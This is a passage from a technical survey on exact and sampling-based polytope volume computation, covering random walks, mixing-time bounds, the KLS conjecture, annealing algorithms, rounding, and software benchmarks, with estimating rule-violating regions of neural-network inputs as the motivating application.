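Exact volumes can sometimes be computed well above ten dimensions. Emiris and Fisikopoulos reported that several packages, including Normaliz, can't handle general polytopes above 15 dimensions, but Bruns and Ichim dispute this in *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice* (2018). In *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021), Bruns and Ichim used Normaliz to compute the volumes of 119-dimensional polytopes on a 44-core server. A polytope with 124 inequalities took 70 seconds, one with 125 took 1 hour 42 minutes, and one with 126 took about 11 hours. For one with 128, preparing 39 billion simplices took 125 hours and 646 GB of memory, and adding up their volumes took another 9 hours on a computing cluster.

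These polytopes are close to simplices, since a 119-dimensional simplex already has 120 facets. A piece of a network's domain usually keeps many of the 2n sides of the input box, so the times for cubes are a better guide. Using 32 threads, Normaliz's version of Lawrence's method took 7 seconds for a 20-dimensional cube, 2 minutes for 24 dimensions and an hour for 28. (Normaliz normally recognises cubes and uses a shortcut, which Bruns switched off for the test.)

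Faster computers raise the limit only slightly. On these cubes, each extra dimension multiplies the time by about 2.2, so a computer 100 times faster would handle about six more dimensions in the same time. VINCI's programs ran roughly 100 times faster in 2020 than in 1997, and Enge still concludes that it is not possible to go much further. For an image with 784 pixels, the exact volume is infeasible to compute unless the polytope has some special structure.

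For ACAS Xu, computing the volumes is feasible even in the hard case where StarV found 80,621 violating polytopes. Lasserre's method took 0.14 seconds on an eight-dimensional polytope with 20 facets and 1,115 vertices. A five-dimensional polytope with 20 facets has at most 272 vertices, so it should take less time. Even at 0.14 seconds each, all the polytopes would take about three hours on one core, or 12 minutes on 16 cores. StarV's run took 21 minutes on 16 cores. Polytopes with many more facets would take longer.

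## Drawing uniform random points from a polytope

For most polytopes, exact volume methods become infeasible between 10 and 30 dimensions. In higher dimensions, programs estimate the volume from random points inside the polytope. The points have to be *uniform*, meaning that each part of the polytope receives points in proportion to its volume.

### Why rejection fails in high dimensions

The simplest method draws uniform points from a box around the polytope and keeps those that satisfy all the inequalities. The kept points are exactly uniform over the polytope. In the two-input example, the bounding box of the trapezoid of violating inputs runs from 1/2 to 1 in x₁ and from 3/4 to 1 in x₂. The trapezoid fills three quarters of this box, so on average three draws in four are kept.

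In high dimensions, almost no draws succeed. Suppose a network breaks its rule in one corner of the unit cube, where x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ 1. This piece touches every side of the cube, so no smaller box contains it, but its volume is only 1/n!. The program keeps one point in 120 with five inputs, one in 3.6 million with ten, and one in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ with 20. (This piece is a simplex, which has its own direct sampling method. For a general polytope, a program could pick a simplex from a triangulation and draw a point in it, but in high dimensions the triangulation is too expensive.)

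A *random walk* avoids the box by starting at a point of the polytope and taking random steps that depend only on its current position. With the right rule for the steps, the distribution of its position approaches the uniform distribution, and the *mixing time* is the number of steps until the two are close. The usual measure of closeness is *total variation distance*, the largest gap, over all regions, between the probability that the walk is in a region and that region's share of the volume. This error is additive, so a walk with a total variation distance of 0.01 may never visit a region that fills less than 1% of the polytope. The error carries over to any estimate that uses the walk's points, whether for one polytope or for a union.

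### The walks and the cost of a step

The *ball walk* draws a point uniformly from a ball of fixed radius around the current position. If the new point satisfies all m inequalities, the walk moves there, and otherwise it stays where it is. Checking the inequalities takes about mn multiplications. The user has to choose the radius. A large radius causes many rejections, and a small one slows progress.

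*Hit-and-run* needs no radius (Zhang, 2026, *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*). From a point x, it takes the following steps.

1. Draw a random direction θ, for instance by drawing n normal random numbers and scaling the resulting vector to length 1.
2. For each inequality, compute the slack sᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ·x and the product aᵢ·θ. The point x + λθ satisfies the inequality as long as λ(aᵢ·θ) ≤ sᵢ, which limits λ from above if aᵢ·θ is positive and from below if it is negative. The tightest two limits are the ends of the *chord*, the part of the line that lies in the polytope.
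3. Draw λ uniformly between these limits and move to x + λθ.

Computing the products aᵢ·θ takes about mn multiplications. The program can store the slacks and update them by subtracting λ(aᵢ·θ), which takes only m more multiplications.

*Coordinate hit-and-run* moves parallel to a randomly chosen axis at each step. If θ points along axis j, aᵢ·θ is the j-th coefficient of the i-th inequality, so a step takes about m operations instead of mn.

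We can follow one such step in the trapezoid. Take x = (0.9, 0.9) and the first axis, so θ = (1, 0).

| Inequality | Slack at x | aᵢ·θ | Limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 0.1 | 1 | λ ≤ 0.1 |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.1 | 0 | none |
| −x₂ ≤ −3/4 | 0.15 | 0 | none |
| −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −3/2 | 0.3 | −1 | λ ≥ −0.3 |

The chord therefore runs from x₁ = 0.6 to x₁ = 1. If the randomly chosen point falls a quarter of the way along, the walk moves to (0.7, 0.9). From there, a step along the second axis would move x₂ to a random value between 0.8 and 1.

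Hit-and-run preserves the uniform distribution because its moves are symmetric. The probability density of moving from x to y depends only on the distance between the two points and the length of the chord through them, so the density of moving from y to x is the same. If the current point is uniformly distributed, a step therefore moves as much probability into each region as out of it.

The *Dikin walk* draws its next point from the ellipsoid {y : Σ (aᵢ·(y − x)/sᵢ)² ≤ r²}, which the slacks determine, and uses an acceptance test to keep the distribution uniform. Stretching the polytope stretches the ellipsoid in the same way, so thin polytopes don't slow the walk down. However, building the ellipsoid takes on the order of mn² operations per step. The *billiard walk* sends a particle in a random direction for a random distance and reflects it whenever it hits a facet. Each reflection takes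 about as much computation as finding a chord. The *In-and-Out walk* first adds normal noise to the current point, which may take it outside the polytope. It then draws points from a normal distribution around the noisy point until one lands inside. Each draw takes about mn multiplications.

### Bottlenecks

A walk mixes slowly if it rarely leaves some large region. For a region S that fills at most half of the polytope, the *escape probability* is the chance that one step from a uniform random point in S leads out of S. The *conductance* Φ of the walk is the smallest escape probability over all such regions. A region with a small escape probability is a *bottleneck*.

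For example, suppose the ball walk has radius δ and runs on an interval of length L. From a point at distance t < δ from the middle, it crosses to the other half with probability (δ − t)/(2δ). Averaging over the left half gives an escape probability of δ/(2L), which is 1 in 200 if the interval is 100 times as long as the radius. Mixing takes much longer than 200 steps because the walk often reverses direction, and the time grows as (L/δ)².

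The *spectral gap* directly measures how fast a walk converges. The *χ²-divergence* of a distribution from the uniform distribution is the average squared relative error of its density, where the average is taken over uniform points. If hit-and-run has spectral gap λ, each step multiplies the χ²-divergence by at most (1 − λ)², so the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/λ. For walks with symmetric moves, λ lies between Φ²/2 and 2Φ. In the interval example, λ is about 1.6(δ/L)².

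A union of polytopes can have narrow necks, which a convex body can't, and it may even be in separate parts. In Forets and Schilling's parabola example, the preimage consists of two intervals about 146 apart, and a ball walk with a small radius would never cross between them. A program should therefore run a separate walk in each violating polytope.

### The Poincaré constant and the KLS conjecture

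The *Poincaré constant* C_P describes the bottlenecks of the polytope itself, whatever walk one uses. It is the smallest number for which

Var f(X) ≤ C_P · E|∇f(X)|²

holds for every smooth function f, where X is a uniform random point. A large C_P means that some function varies a lot across the polytope although it changes slowly everywhere. A walk with short steps has trouble evening out such a function.

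If f is the coordinate x₁, its gradient has length 1, so C_P is at least the variance of x₁. The same holds for every other direction, so C_P is at least the polytope's largest variance in any direction.

In 1995, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured that C_P is also at most a universal constant times this largest variance. In geometric terms, this *KLS conjecture* asserts that a flat cut is always close to the worst bottleneck in a convex body. (The *KLS constant* in the literature is, up to a fixed factor, the square root of the largest possible C_P for bodies whose variance is 1 in every direction.)

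For such bodies, the 1995 paper proved only that C_P is at most of order n. Klartag lowered this order to log n in 2023, and Letwin (2026) lowered it to √(log n) in *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)*. In October 2026, several preprints claimed to remove the dependence on n entirely. In *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) leave the constant unspecified and credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs. In *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), who also worked with AI models, obtain C_P ≤ 25. In *Quantitative Convergence of Hit-and-Run Beyond Log-Concavity via Variational Hypocoercivity*, Lörler and Oberdörster (2026) already treat the constant bound as established.

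The proofs are very recent, so some caution seems sensible. Little here depends on them, though, because log n is only 6.7 for an image with 784 pixels, and the unknown constants in the running-time bounds below may well be larger.

### Warm and cold starts

How long a walk takes also depends on its starting distribution. A starting distribution is *M-warm* if its density is at most M times the uniform density everywhere. A *warm start* has a small M, such as 2. A single point is not M-warm for any M, and most starting distributions that are easy to produce are *cold*, meaning that M is very large.

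For a cube in 20 dimensions, a natural start is a uniform point in the largest ball inside the cube. This ball fills only 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube, so M is about 40 million.

The ball walk can get stuck from a cold start. Very close to a corner of this cube, only about one proposal in 2²⁰ lands inside, so the walk may stay in place for a million steps. Kook and Vempala (2026), in *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run*, note that the time for the ball walk and for In-and-Out must grow at least linearly with M. Volume algorithms avoid this problem by annealing, which moves through a series of distributions, each a warm start for the next.

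Hit-and-run works much better near a corner. Its chords there are short, but their length is roughly proportional to the distance from the corner, so the walk can multiply that distance at each step instead of adding a fixed amount to it. The proven bound on its running time grows only with log M. For a total variation distance of 0.01 in the 20-dimensional cube, starting from the ball instead of a 2-warm distribution raises the logarithmic factor from about 8 to about 25.

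### Isotropic position

A polytope is in *isotropic position* if its centre of mass is at the origin and a uniform random point in it has variance 1 in every direction. An invertible affine map can put any polytope with positive volume in this position. The map takes uniform points to uniform points, so a program can sample in the new coordinates and transform the points back.

An isotropic polytope contains the unit ball, and the ball walk in it can typically use a radius of order 1/√n. A step of this length moves about 1/n in any given direction. Random steps partly cancel, so N steps move the walk about √N/n in that direction, and moving one standard deviation takes about n² steps.

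If the polytope still contains a unit ball but has standard deviation 1,000 in one direction, then by the same argument the walk needs a million times as many steps. In general, the ball walk needs on the order of n²κ membership queries, up to logarithmic factors, where κ ≥ 1 is an upper bound on the variance in every direction. Liu, Stepin and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding*, reduce this to n²√κ from a warm start. Their sampler follows a particle that travels in straight lines and reflects off the boundary, much as in a billiard walk, with occasional small random steps. For κ = 10⁶, the factor multiplying n² falls from a million to a thousand. Rounding algorithms go further by finding coordinates in which κ itself is small.

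Pieces of a ReLU network's domain can easily be this thin. If two neurons switch on along nearly parallel hyperplanes, the inputs that activate only one of them form a narrow slice.

### How fast hit-and-run mixes

Lovász proved in 1999 that hit-and-run mixes in polynomial time from a warm start. In 2006, Lovász and Vempala extended this to cold starts. For a body that contains a ball of radius r and lies in a ball of radius R, they proved that the number of steps needed is at most about n²R²/r² times a logarithm that depends on the start and the accuracy.

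This can't be improved for bodies in general. In a long cylinder of length 2R whose cross-section is a unit ball, most points lie close to the curved side when the dimension n is high. A chord in a random direction from such a point is about 1/√n long, and only about 1/√n of that length is along the axis. Each step therefore moves about 1/n along the cylinder, and the walk takes on the order of n²R² steps to cover its length.

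An isotropic body may extend to a distance of about n from its centre, so the formula n²R²/r² gives a bound of about n⁴ steps. Lovász and Vempala improved this to about n³ by using the typical distance from the centre, √n, instead of the largest. Chen and Eldan proved in a paper published in 2026 that hit-and-run can match the ball walk's n², which had been an open question.

The table omits constant factors from the bounds. C is the largest Poincaré constant of any isotropic convex body, and ε is the permitted distance from the uniform distribution.

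| Result | Body | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lovász and Vempala | between balls of radius r and R | n²(R/r)² log(M/ε) |
| Lovász and Vempala | isotropic | n³ log³(M/ε) |
| Chen and Eldan | isotropic | n²C (M/ε)¹¹ log⁵(M/ε) |
| Zhang | isotropic | n²C log³(M/ε) |
| Kook and Vempala | contains a unit ball | n²C_P log(M/ε) |
| Kook and Vempala, coordinate version | contains a unit ball | n³C_P log(M/ε) |

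(Kook and Vempala measure both the start and the error by χ²-divergence, so their M and ε have a slightly different meaning.)

Chen and Eldan's bound has the right dependence on n, but its factor of (M/ε)¹¹ makes it too large to use as a number of steps. With M = 2 and ε = 0.01, this factor alone is 2 × 10²⁵. Zhang replaces it with a power of a logarithm, which is about 150 for the same values. Zhang's proof bounds the conductance. Lovász and Vempala's argument reduces the problem to one line segment through the body, so their bound has to cover the longest possible segment. Zhang instead divides the body into a family of segments and averages over them, so the bound depends only on the typical spread along a segment. The theorem still requires a warm start.

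Kook and Vempala bound the spectral gap directly, proving that it is at least of order 1/(n²C_P) for any convex body that contains a unit ball. With Klartag's bound on C_P, about n² log n · log(M/ε) steps are enough on a nearly isotropic body. If the October preprints are correct, the log n factor disappears. The result also covers a start from a single interior point, because the walk has a density after one step. Kook and Vempala disclose that GPT 5.6 Pro suggested a preliminary version of their main technique.

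The factor n² reflects how close typical points are to the boundary. Shrinking a body by a factor of 1 − 1/(2n) leaves about 61% of its volume, so more than a third of uniform random points lie in a thin outer shell, where chords tend to be short. Kook and Vempala therefore use a version of the Poincaré inequality that multiplies |∇f|² by the squared distance to the boundary. They show that the constant in this inequality is at most of order n²C_P for a body containing a unit ball.

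The proven bound on the number of steps is n times larger for coordinate hit-and-run, but each step takes 1/n as many operations on a polytope with m general inequalities. The bound on total operations is therefore the same for both versions, about n³m on a nearly isotropic polytope. Which version is faster in practice depends on the polytope.

### Using the points

Consecutive points of a walk are close together, so N of them contain less information than N independent points. Once a walk with spectral gap λ has mixed, averaging over N steps is at least as accurate as averaging over about λN/2 independent points.

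Many programs *thin* the walk, keeping only every k-th point. Thinning discards information, so it makes sense only if using a point takes longer than producing one. One run of the image classifier that Baluta and colleagues considered took 70.9 milliseconds, far longer than a hit-and-run step, so it is better to take many steps between runs. If the program only has to check whether each point satisfies a few inequalities, there is little reason to thin.

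The spectral gap is usually unknown, so users rely on *convergence diagnostics*. One common check measures the correlation between points k steps apart and converts it into an *effective sample size*, the number of independent points that would give the same accuracy. Another runs several walks and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than the variation within each walk explains, the walks haven't mixed.

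Both checks can fail on thin polytopes. An example is coordinate hit-and-run started at the centre of the strip of the unit square where x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.001. Away from the ends of the strip, each step draws a value of x₁ − x₂ that is independent of all earlier ones, so a diagnostic that follows this difference would indicate perfect mixing. But each chord is only 0.002 long, so the walk needs on the order of a million steps to explore the strip from one end to the other. After 10,000 steps, it has typically moved only about 0.04 from the centre. Several walks started at the centre would also give fairly similar results, since none of them has gone far.

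Ordinary hit-and-run needs only around a thousand steps on this strip, because it occasionally picks a direction close to the diagonal and makes a long jump. In high dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with a single long axis, so this advantage disappears.

Starting the walks far apart helps. A program can maximise several random linear functions over the polytope by linear programming and start near the points it finds. It should also track the position along the polytope's longest directions, not only the original coordinates. When the number of inputs is small, a stronger test is to cut the polytope in two, compute both volumes exactly, and compare each part's share of the volume with its share of the sampled points.

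### Proven and practical walk lengths

The proven bounds hold even for the worst polytope, and many polytopes need far fewer steps. On a cube, each step of coordinate hit-and-run replaces one coordinate with a fresh uniform number, so the point is exactly uniform once every coordinate has been replaced. With 100 inputs, this happens within 921 steps with 99% probability. The general bound for coordinate hit-and-run with n inputs is of order n³, which is a million steps for 100 inputs, ignoring the constant and logarithmic factor.

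Programs often use walks much shorter than even the cube would require. Emiris and Fisikopoulos's widely used program for estimating volumes takes about 10 + n/10 steps between points in n dimensions, which is 20 steps in 100 dimensions. Such short walks can work because each one starts from a nearly uniform point, and because an average doesn't need independent points. But no theorem guarantees that they will work, and the thin strip shows that a short walk can fail even with two inputs.

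For a network the size of ACAS Xu, there is no need to risk a short walk. With five inputs and 20 inequalities, a hit-and-run step takes about 100 multiplications, so even 10,000 steps between points take only milliseconds. With 784 pixels, a long walk takes much more time. Suppose a piece has the 1,568 inequalities of the input box, 250 for neurons and one for the rule. The box inequalities involve only one coordinate each, so a step takes about 200,000 multiplications. If we allow n² steps, or about 615,000, a single nearly independent point takes 1.2 × 10¹¹ multiplications, or around 12 seconds at ten billion per second. This gives users a strong incentive to shorten the walk, but they should at least repeat the calculation with walks several times as long and see whether the estimate changes.

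## Estimating the volume of one polytope from random points

We can use random points from a polytope K to estimate the fraction of K that a smaller body inside it fills. If we know the smaller body's volume, dividing it by that fraction gives an estimate of the volume of K.

In the two-input example, the circle with centre (7/8, 7/8) and radius 1/8 lies inside the trapezoid of violating inputs. Its area is π/64, which is π/6, or about 52%, of the trapezoid's area. A program can estimate the trapezoid's area by drawing 364 independent points from the trapezoid and dividing the circle's area by the fraction of points that fall in the circle. The standard error is 5%. For any polytope in H-representation, a single linear program finds the largest ball inside it.

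In high dimensions, too few random points usually land in this ball. For example, it fills only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional cube. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan's 1989 algorithm, the first to estimate the volume of any convex body in polynomial time, addresses this by using a chain of bodies between the ball and K.

### The product method

Suppose K contains the ball of radius r around the origin and lies in the ball of radius R. Let Kᵢ be the part of K within distance 2^(i/n) r of the origin, for i = 0, 1, …, ℓ, where ℓ is n log₂(R/r) rounded up. K₀ is then the inner ball and K_ℓ is K itself. If pᵢ is the share of Kᵢ that Kᵢ₋₁ fills, then

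vol K = vol K₀ / (p₁p₂⋯p_ℓ).

Each phase of the algorithm estimates one pᵢ by running a random walk in Kᵢ and counting how many of the walk's points lie in Kᵢ₋₁.

Each of these shares is at least 1/2. If x lies in Kᵢ, then x/2^(1/n) lies in the next smaller ball. It also lies in K, because K is convex and contains the origin. Kᵢ₋₁ therefore contains a copy of Kᵢ shrunk by the factor 2^(1/n), and this copy has half the volume of Kᵢ.

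For n = 10 and R/r = 10, the chain has 34 phases. In ten dimensions we can always choose coordinates that give this ratio, because the largest ellipsoid inside a convex body contains the whole body when scaled up by a factor of n. This is John's theorem, which Vempala, Jia and colleagues (2021) recall in *Reducing Isotropy to KLS*.

The *relative variance* of an estimate is its variance divided by the square of its mean. With k independent points, the estimate of pᵢ has relative variance (1 − pᵢ)/(pᵢk), which is at most 1/k. If independent estimates have relative variances v₁, …, v_ℓ, their product has relative variance

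(1 + v₁)(1 + v₂)⋯(1 + v_ℓ) − 1 ≈ v₁ + v₂ + … + v_ℓ.

In the example the sum is at most 34/k. A standard error of 5% means a relative variance of 0.0025, so k = 34/0.0025 = 13,600 points per phase are enough, or 462,400 in all. Sampling directly from the outer ball could take 4 × 10¹² points for the same error, since K may fill as little as 10⁻¹⁰ of the ball.

So few points are enough because errors in different phases partly cancel. Requiring a standard error of 5%/34 in every phase would take 462,400 points per phase, or 15.7 million in total.

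Longer steps between the bodies reduce the number of phases but make the shares smaller. If the radius doubles in every phase, four phases are enough, but a share can be as low as 1/1,024, and the method needs about 6.5 million points in total. Keeping every share at 1/4 or more requires 17 phases and 346,800 points, so the best step is only slightly longer than the original.

The points from a walk are only approximately uniform. Lovász and Vempala (2003), in *Simulated Annealing in Convex Bodies and an O∗(n⁴) Volume Algorithm*, handle this with an argument they call "divine intervention". If a point's distribution is within total variation distance η of uniform, we can treat the point as exactly uniform except with probability η. For 462,400 points and η = 10⁻⁸, the chance that at least one point is an exception is below 0.5%. The proven walk lengths grow only as a power of log(1/η), so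 η can be small without making the walks too long.

### Better walks and simulated annealing

The original algorithm needed about n²³ oracle calls, though Lovász and Vempala give the exponent as about 26. Most of these calls came from its random walk between the cells of a grid. *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* (Jia, Laddha and colleagues, 2020) lists the improvements that followed. Sharper bounds on bottlenecks lowered the exponent to 16, Lovász's ball walk to 10, and a better error analysis by Dyer and Frieze to 8. Lovász and Simonovits, in *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm*, reached n⁷ log² n, and n⁶ log⁴ n for polytopes with polynomially many facets. In 1997, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits reached n⁵, with about n phases, n points per phase and n³ steps per point.

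All these algorithms used nested bodies, which require about n phases. Most of a high-dimensional body's volume lies close to its surface, so if one phase enlarged the ball by much more than a fraction 1/n, hardly any of the random points would land in the smaller ball.

Lovász and Vempala replaced the bodies with smooth densities. They add one coordinate x₀ and build an (n + 1)-dimensional body K′ shaped like a sharpened pencil, with a cone at the tip, where x₀ = 0, and a shaft with cross-section K. On K′ they use densities proportional to e^(−a x₀). When a is large, nearly all the probability is in the cone, so a simple formula gives the integral

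Z(a) = ∫ e^(−a x₀) dx over K′.

As a approaches zero, the density becomes uniform and Z(a) approaches the volume of K′. The *cooling schedule*, the list of values that a takes, starts at 2n and follows

aᵢ₊₁ = (1 − 1/√n) aᵢ.

In each phase, the program draws k points with density proportional to e^(−aᵢx₀) and averages e^((aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁)x₀) over them. The expected value of this average is exactly Z(aᵢ₊₁)/Z(aᵢ). Multiplying all the ratios by Z(a₀) gives the volume of K′. K′ fills more than half of the uncut pencil, so one more round of uniform sampling converts the volume of K′ into the volume of K.

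Within the cone, x₀ has mean (n + 1)/a and standard deviation √(n + 1)/a, so its relative spread is about 1/√n. Multiplying a by 1 − 1/√n therefore moves the mean by about one standard deviation, and neighbouring densities still overlap well. Lovász and Vempala prove that a single point's ratio has relative variance at most e − 1 ≈ 1.7. About √n phases with √n points each are then enough, and at n³ steps per point the total is about n⁴ steps.

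### Gaussian cooling

Cousins and Vempala (2014), in *Gaussian Cooling and O∗(n³) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume*, use normal densities restricted to K,

f(σ², x) = exp(−‖x‖²/(2σ²)) for x in K, and 0 elsewhere.

They assume that K contains the unit ball and lies in a ball of radius C√n. The first variance is σ₀² = 1/(4n). A point from this normal distribution is typically at distance 1/2 from the origin, so nearly all of the distribution lies inside the unit ball and its integral over K is close to (2πσ₀²)^(n/2). The variance then grows according to

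- σᵢ₊₁² = σᵢ²(1 + 1/n) while σᵢ² ≤ 1;
- σᵢ₊₁² = σᵢ²(1 + σᵢ²/(2C²n)) after that.

Once σ² passes C²n, the density varies across K by a factor of at most √e ≈ 1.65, and a final phase jumps to the uniform distribution. In each phase, the program draws points X₁, …, X_k from the current density and computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = (1/k) Σ exp(‖Xⱼ‖²/(2σᵢ²) − ‖Xⱼ‖²/(2σᵢ₊₁²)),

which estimates the ratio of the next integral to the current one. The volume estimate is (2πσ₀²)^(n/2) times the product of all the Wᵢ.

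The algorithm is faster because each random point takes fewer steps to generate. A normal density with variance σ², restricted to a convex body, has a Poincaré constant of at most σ² whatever the body's shape, so Cousins and Vempala didn't need the KLS conjecture. The ball walk takes about n² steps per point while σ² ≤ 1 and about σ²n² after that. The schedule offsets this growth by raising σ² proportionally faster. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the factor 1/ε².

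| Algorithm | Phases | Points per phase | Steps per point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | n | n | n³ | n⁵ |
| Lovász and Vempala | √n | √n | n³ | n⁴ |
| Cousins and Vempala, while σ² ≤ 1 | n | 1 | n² | n³ |
| Cousins and Vempala, each later doubling of σ² | n/σ² | 1 | σ²n² | n³ |

A constant number of points per phase is enough because the density changes little from one phase to the next. The ratio computed at each point has a relative variance of at most about 1/(2n) in the early phases and σ²/(2C²n) in the later ones.

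By these bounds, Gaussian cooling needs fewer points than the nested balls only in high dimensions. For n = 10 and R/r = 10, it takes about 240 phases with 2,700 points each, or about 640,000 points for a standard error of 5%, while the nested balls need 462,400. For n = 100 and R/r ≈ 32, Gaussian cooling needs about 10 million points and the nested balls need 99.6 million.

### Rounding

The n³ bound holds only for a *well-rounded* body, meaning that it contains the unit ball and its points have an average squared distance of order n from the origin. If that average is R², the bound becomes R²n². Thin polytopes therefore need to be rounded first. Until 2020, the best rounding algorithm for general bodies took n⁴ queries.

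Rounding K means applying a linear map that gives it nearly equal variance in every direction. The map comes from the covariance matrix of K, which can be estimated from about n random points, up to a logarithmic factor. But drawing those points quickly requires a body that is already round. Lovász and Vempala therefore start with the part of K inside a small ball, round it, double the ball's radius, and repeat. The number of rounds is only logarithmic in R/r, but each round takes about n points at n³ steps per point.

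Jia and colleagues noticed that a few points are enough to tell long directions from short ones. Their algorithm stretches the short directions, which enlarges the ball that fits inside the body, so the next points take less work to draw. The algorithm can then draw more points and get a better estimate with about the same work per round. In their 2020 paper, they claim a bound of n³ψ² queries, where ψ is the KLS constant. The best bound on ψ at the time was of order n^(1/4), which gave n^3.5.

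Later bounds on ψ would have brought this close to n³, but the argument assumed that if the part of K inside one ellipsoid is isotropic, the part inside an ellipsoid twice as large is still well-rounded. Liu and colleagues describe this assumption as a conjecture and disprove it with a counterexample in which one doubling raises the average squared distance from the centre from n to order n². The current version of Jia and colleagues' algorithm enlarges the radius by a factor of only 1 + 1/√n at a time, so for general bodies it needs about √n rounds of n³ queries each, again n^3.5 in total.

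In a preprint dated 6 October 2026, Liu, Peng, Stepin and Tang lower this to Õ(n³), where the tilde means the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. They weight the points of K by exp(−t‖x‖²/2), start with a large t, and halve it until the weights are nearly uniform. After each halving, the variance in the old coordinates may be as large as n² in some direction, up to logarithmic factors. For such a distribution, the ball walk would need n⁴ queries per point, but their sampler needs only n³ because its bound grows with the square root of the variance. The algorithm then stretches the short directions in stages. When the ball inside has radius ρ, the algorithm draws about ρ points at n³/ρ queries each, so every stage takes about n³ queries.

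### Upper and lower bounds

For any convex body K with known inner and outer radii, rounding K and then applying Gaussian cooling estimates its volume in Õ(n³/ε²) queries. The radii affect this bound only through a logarithm. The preprint is only days old, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs.

The same paper proves that rounding needs at least about n³/log² n queries. The proof uses random polytopes that have almost the same variance in every direction but whose centre of mass lies off the origin in a hidden direction. A rounding algorithm has to centre the body, so it must find that direction, which requires information proportional to n. The information gained from each membership query is at most about log² n/n² on average, even if the oracle also returns the first inequality that the point violates.

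This lower bound doesn't apply to volume, because an algorithm might estimate the volume without rounding the body. For volume, Liu and colleagues cite only a lower bound of about n² queries, which Rademacher and Vempala proved in 2008. The true exponent could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 3.

Rademacher and Vempala's bound holds even for parallelotopes, the n-dimensional counterparts of parallelograms. Like the limits on deterministic algorithms, it applies only to algorithms that access the shape through an oracle. A program that is given a parallelotope's inequalities can compute its volume from one determinant.

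For explicit polytopes, the number of arithmetic operations matters more than the number of queries. Each membership query takes about mn multiplications, so n³ queries take about mn⁴. *Faster polytope rounding, sampling, and volume computation via a sublinear "Ball Walk"* (2019) introduces a version of the ball walk that takes roughly m operations per step on average.

### How much precision is affordable

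Like plain sampling, all these algorithms have a factor of 1/ε² in their running time, so each additional correct decimal digit takes 100 times as many points. The table's figures for the ten-dimensional example with nested balls are based on drawing 1.6 million independent points per second, which is optimistic.

| Standard error | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 462,400 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1% | 11.6 million | 7 seconds |
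| 0.1% | 1.2 billion | 12 minutes |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10²³ | about 2 billion years |

Polynomial-time estimation doesn't contradict the #P-hardness of exact volume, because counting knapsack solutions from volumes requires exact values, and obtaining d digits by sampling takes time proportional to 100ᵈ.

Raising the confidence again takes much less computation than reducing the error. Cousins and Vempala ask for an estimate within relative error ε with probability at least 3/4. The median of 37 independent runs is within the same error with probability at least 99%, because the median is wrong only if at least half of the runs fail.

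### Software and the guarantees it gives up

Cousins and Vempala's proof specifies 10¹⁶ · max(σ², 1) · n² · log(1/ν) steps per point, where ν = (ε/n)¹⁶. For n = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ steps. At 1.6 million steps per second, one point would take more than a million years. Cousins and Vempala chose the constant 10¹⁶ to make the proof work, and no practical program uses it.

PolyVest, the sampling program that Ge and colleagues compared with exact methods, uses the product method with nested balls. It first rounds the polytope with a deterministic ellipsoid algorithm until R/r = 2n, then samples with coordinate hit-and-run. It works through the chain from the outside in, because the points of Kᵢ that land in Kᵢ₋₁ are also uniform in Kᵢ₋₁ and can be reused in the next phase. Since at least half of the volume remains in each phase, this saves at least about half of the points,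 and it cut the running time by over 70% on many polytopes.

The table shows PolyVest's results for cubes with sides of length 2, on one core of a desktop computer. The last column gives the spread over 100 or 1,000 repeated runs.

| Dimensions | True volume | Estimate from one run | Error | Time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,015 | −0.8% | 0.38 s | 4.1% |
| 20 | 1.049 × 10⁶ | 1.088 × 10⁶ | +3.8% | 4.5 s | 4.7% |
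| 30 | 1.074 × 10⁹ | 1.090 × 10⁹ | +1.5% | 23 s | 5.6% |
| 40 | 1.100 × 10¹² | 1.025 × 10¹² | −6.8% | 73 s | 4.4% |

Lasserre's method took 11 minutes on the ten-dimensional polytope with 30 facets. PolyVest took 0.28 seconds on the same polytope, and its estimate was 2.4% off. For random polytopes with 40 dimensions and 100 facets, the standard deviation was 5.8%.

PolyVest uses 1,600ℓ points in each of its ℓ phases. If the points were independent, the standard error would be at most 1/√1,600 = 2.5%. The measured spread is up to about twice that, presumably because consecutive points are close together and the phases share points. The running times suggest that the program takes only about one step per new point, and no theorem covers such a short walk. Cubes are also a favourable test for coordinate hit-and-run, but PolyVest did equally well on a 20-dimensional box that was 100 times as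 long as it was wide and tilted relative to the axes, where its average over 1,000 runs was within 0.1% of the true volume.

If a network has many violating polytopes, their volumes have to be added up. *A Tool for Computing and Estimating the Volume of the Solution Space* (Ge, Ma and Zhang, 2015) describes VolCE, which splits the solutions of a logical formula with linear inequalities into polytopes and runs PolyVest on each one. For 401 polytopes in seven dimensions, this took 5.9 seconds, compared with 802 seconds for computing the exact volumes, and the two totals differed by 0.9%. VolCE took 38 minutes for 8,095 polytopes in 20 dimensions and 11 minutes for 24 polytopes in 50 dimensions.

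To save time, VolCE first makes a rough estimate of every polytope's volume, using 40ℓ points per phase instead of 1,600ℓ. In a second round, it gives each of the larger polytopes a number of points proportional to its estimated volume, up to a limit. This is sensible because, for a fixed total number of points, allocating them in proportion to volume minimizes the error of the sum. In tests, this method used 93% to 97% fewer points and usually changed the total volume by less than 5%. When measuring a violating share, it would spend little time on the many tiny pieces of a network's domain.

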